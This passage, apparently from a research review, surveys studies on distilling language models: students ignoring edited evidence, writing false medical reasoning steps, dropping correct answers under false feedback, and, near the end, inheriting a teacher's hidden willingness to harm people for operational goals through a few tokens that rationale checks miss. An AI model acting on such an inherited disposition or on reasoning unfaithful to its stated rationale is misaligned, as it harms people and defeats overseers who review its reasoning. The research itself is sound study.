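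| Forward KL, at temperature 2 | 48.9 | 45.7 | 24.5 |

Showing the teacher the critical passage improved every result and reduced bypass to below its level before distillation, even though the student never saw the passage marked. A likely reason is that a teacher that has to find one fact in a long paper often produces uncertain scores, and the student is trained on those scores. The method requires someone to mark the evidence for every training question.

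This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that showing a teacher the answer does harm, but their teacher wrote the training text. Here the student writes it, and the teacher's extra information points to something the student can also find in its own input.

If a student improves after its teacher is given extra information, that does not prove the student learned from that information. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), students improved substantially at competition mathematics even when the teacher saw shuffled solutions or unrelated worked examples, and in some settings these worked better than the correct solution. The fall in bypass is harder to explain without the extra information, because bypass measures how the student responds to the document itself. Marking an irrelevant passage for the teacher would still be a useful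 control. In *When Context Returns* (2026), students trained by a teacher with extra context became less accurate in 8 of 14 set-ups when they received that context themselves.

A plausible explanation for the forward KL result is that forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. If the student gives the old answer a probability of 0.999 and another answer 0.001, while the teacher gives them 0.7 and 0.3, reverse KL is about 0.35 and forward KL about 1.46. Reverse KL therefore adds little penalty when the student gives almost no probability to an answer that has substantial probability under the teacher. But with forward KL at this setting, the student also lost its whole gain on the original papers.

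### Two documents for one question

The repair that Xu and colleagues propose applies their result that a question-only student must fail when one question has two answers. SCOTT paired questions with rationales for different answers, whereas this method pairs them with documents. Let $D^0$ and $D^1$ be two versions of a paper that support the answers $a^0$ and $a^1$, and let $s(a \mid q, D)$ be the average log-probability per token that the student gives an answer. The method adds the loss

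$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} ={}& \max\big(0,\; m - s(a^0 \mid q, D^0) + s(a^1 \mid q, D^0)\big)\\
&+ \max\big(0,\; m - s(a^1 \mid q, D^1) + s(a^0 \mid q, D^1)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.2. The full loss is the average on-policy loss over the two documents plus half of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$.

A student that ignores the document prefers $a^0$ to $a^1$ by the same amount $g$ in both cases, so its paired loss, $\max(0, 0.2-g) + \max(0, 0.2+g)$, is at least 0.4. A student that uses the document can reduce this loss to zero without high confidence. For one-token answers, the supported answer only has to be about 1.22 times as probable as the other.

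With this loss, the student scored 42.7 per cent on the edited papers, recovering 3.5 of the 5.3 points lost through on-policy distillation, or 66 per cent. It kept 85 per cent of the gain on the original papers. Across QASPER and PeerQA, students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters recovered between 54 and 66 per cent of the lost accuracy. The bypass rate fell from 35.8 to 25.9 per cent, still well above the undistilled student's 20.1 per cent.

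Xu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Evidence bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, original papers only | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| The same with paired papers | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 62.3 |
| Paired papers and the margin (full method) | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |
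| Paired papers and ordinary answer training | 52.5 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 59.7 |
| Paired papers, answers only, no distillation | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 63.8 |

Most of the fall in bypass came from the paired papers. On their own, they made the student abandon the old answer more often but no more accurate on the edited papers, so a low bypass rate may only mean that the student has become less sure. The gain in accuracy came from the margin. In the last row, plain training on answers, with no teacher, matched the full method on bypass and nearly matched its accuracy on the edited papers.

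The margin might make the student's rationale less necessary, which is a drawback if the student is supposed to use it. The margin scores each answer directly after the question and the document, with no rationale in between, so it trains the student to answer from the document without writing anything first.

### Documents, steps and rationales

Ignoring the document, writing false steps and ignoring one's own rationale are separate failures. Suppose a student with the strawberry question also gets a document which states that this farm grows its plants at shoulder height, so that the right answer is "yes":

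| What the student does | Uses the document | Writes only true steps | Uses its rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that picking here means bending, and answers "no" because of that | No | No | Yes |
| Writes that the plants are at shoulder height, but would have answered "yes" whatever it wrote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes that picking at shoulder height cures back pain, and answers "yes" because of that | Yes | No | Yes |

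Xu and colleagues measured the first failure, and their share of supported claims measures something close to the second. They note that their tests concern behaviour and do not directly verify internal reasoning. Because the student writes a new rationale for each version of the paper, an edit that changes the answer may do so through the rationale or independently of it. An answer that stays the same may come from a rationale that repeats the old fact, in which case the student ignored the document but used its own rationale. Their paired papers would make a good test of the third failure. A researcher could keep the original paper in place, insert the rationale the student wrote for the edited one, and see which answer the student gives.

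### Better answers, worse steps

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, looked for false steps in medical rationales. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two rationales for each of 10,178 US medical licensing questions, and they trained the student, Qwen3-8B, on these rationales in the standard way. They then split the student's own rationales into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately, given the question and the correct answer. They told it to ignore tone and confidence and decide only whether the facts were wrong.

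After distillation, the student's accuracy on the 1,273 test questions rose from 72.9 to 76.3 per cent for a single answer, and from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent for a vote among 64 attempts. The share of steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6 to 50.3 per cent, although the teacher's rate was 17.3 per cent. The student wrote fewer steps per question, but the number with errors rose from about 2.4 to 3.2. In one example, both versions of the student chose the right option, but the distilled one confused a kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

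Half is probably too high as an absolute figure, because a step counts as false if any claim in it is wrong. Two clinical experts, who did not know which model had written each step, found lower error rates in a sample of 450 steps, but the rates still rose clearly after distillation, from 22.8 to 35.8 per cent by one expert's count and from 23.7 to 36.6 per cent by the other's. Results from two smaller judge models also showed more errors after distillation, but these models gave no verdict on more than half of the steps, so their results are weak support.

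The gain in accuracy did not require better medical reasoning, and a correct multiple-choice answer does not show that the student understands the medicine. In the vote among 64 attempts, distillation changed 159 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the undistilled student's second most common answer, so a modest shift of probability was enough to make it the winner.

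Some of the errors came from showing the teacher the answer, which Jiang and colleagues did for the questions that were hardest for the teacher. This produced 4.3 per cent of the rationales. When they left these rationales out, the average increase in errors per question fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

Filtering by the final answer would not catch the rest. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate still rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent. This matters if developers use the student's rationales to train another model.

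The increase was smaller in larger students, from 31.5 to 37.9 per cent with 14 billion parameters and from 22.8 to 30.6 per cent with 32 billion. There was no increase on ARC's science questions, whose rationales are short and closely tied to the answer. Distillation improved both the answers and the steps of Mistral-7B, which began with only 48.6 per cent accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer gives little evidence of whether a long explanation is true, and when the student is capable enough to imitate an expert's manner but lacks the expert's knowledge.

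The audit also includes a limited test of whether students ignore their own rationales. Jiang and colleagues cut the rationales short after each step and asked for an answer. Before the student saw any of the rationale, the average probability it gave its eventual answer fell from 0.75 to 0.64 with distillation, and it settled on that answer slightly later. If distillation had taught the student to choose first and justify afterwards, one would expect a higher probability and an earlier answer. The result also agrees with the finding by Lewis-Lim and colleagues that distilled students often change their first answer. But 0.64 is still high for a choice among four options, and an answer that the student settles on late may still come from the question rather than the rationale. Correcting a false step and asking again would show whether the student had relied on it.

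### What else students pick up

A student can also imitate reasoning without learning what supports an answer. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Kimi K3, had access to the recorded product while writing its rationales. Distillation raised the student's accuracy from 1.2 to 31.0 per cent, and further training on its own successful attempts raised it to 42.8 per cent. The student reconsidered its reasoning, with phrases such as "wait", in every response before distillation and in 13 per cent afterwards, close to the teacher's 11 per cent.

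Aneesh and colleagues told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. This lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with a neutral request to review the answer, and by 9.2 points after the further training. Unlike the students of Xu and colleagues, which kept answers that the evidence contradicted, this student gave up correct answers without being offered any evidence. This makes it doubtful that the chemical argument supported the answer, but the student wrote a new response each time, so the test does not isolate the effect of the rationale.

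The chemistry student beat its teacher by wide margins on some kinds of reaction, such as oxidations, for which the dataset often leaves out the reagent that causes the change. The teacher usually concluded that no reaction would occur unless it was shown the product, in which case it wrote a fluent explanation. The student may have partly learned a spurious correlation, that a reaction always happens in this dataset, and learned to attach a chemical explanation to it.

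Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. For six smaller models, it fell from 0.53 to 0.34 after distillation from R1, although their average accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.0 per cent. The students had learned to write long reasoning without learning when the length was useful. Some of the text may therefore be padding, but a student's answer can still depend on the rest.

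Other audits trace where a student's reasoning comes from, or test whether the student can use reasoning it is given. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability of each sentence under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Most sentences were either much more likely under the teacher than under the original student, or about equally likely under both and made more likely by distillation. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave students the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution. A model with 0.6 billion parameters completed it correctly 71.0 per cent of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 91.9 per cent of the time. Neither result shows that a student's answer depends on the reasoning, because a sentence that comes from the teacher can have no effect on the answer, and a student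 that finishes a solution correctly might have solved the problem without help.

Students can inherit a teacher's disposition even when the rationales show hardly any trace of it. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of one teacher, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for an operational goal. Both then answered ordinary science and knowledge questions, and the students learned only from correct responses. In later tests about running an operation, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 31 per cent of the time, and a student of the harm-avoiding teacher 59 per cent. With on-policy distillation, where the students never saw the teacher's text, the difference was smaller, at 28 against 36 per cent. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also reports a side effect of learning from a reasoning teacher, with distilled models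 giving stereotyped responses to 10.5 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2 per cent of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss reduced the difference between the students by 28 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 per cent for another student, compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens. A student's decision can therefore have a cause that readers would not find by checking the rationales it learned from. Tang and Yen let the students reason before choosing but did not edit that reasoning, so it is unknown whether the cause acts through the student's own rationale or independently of it.
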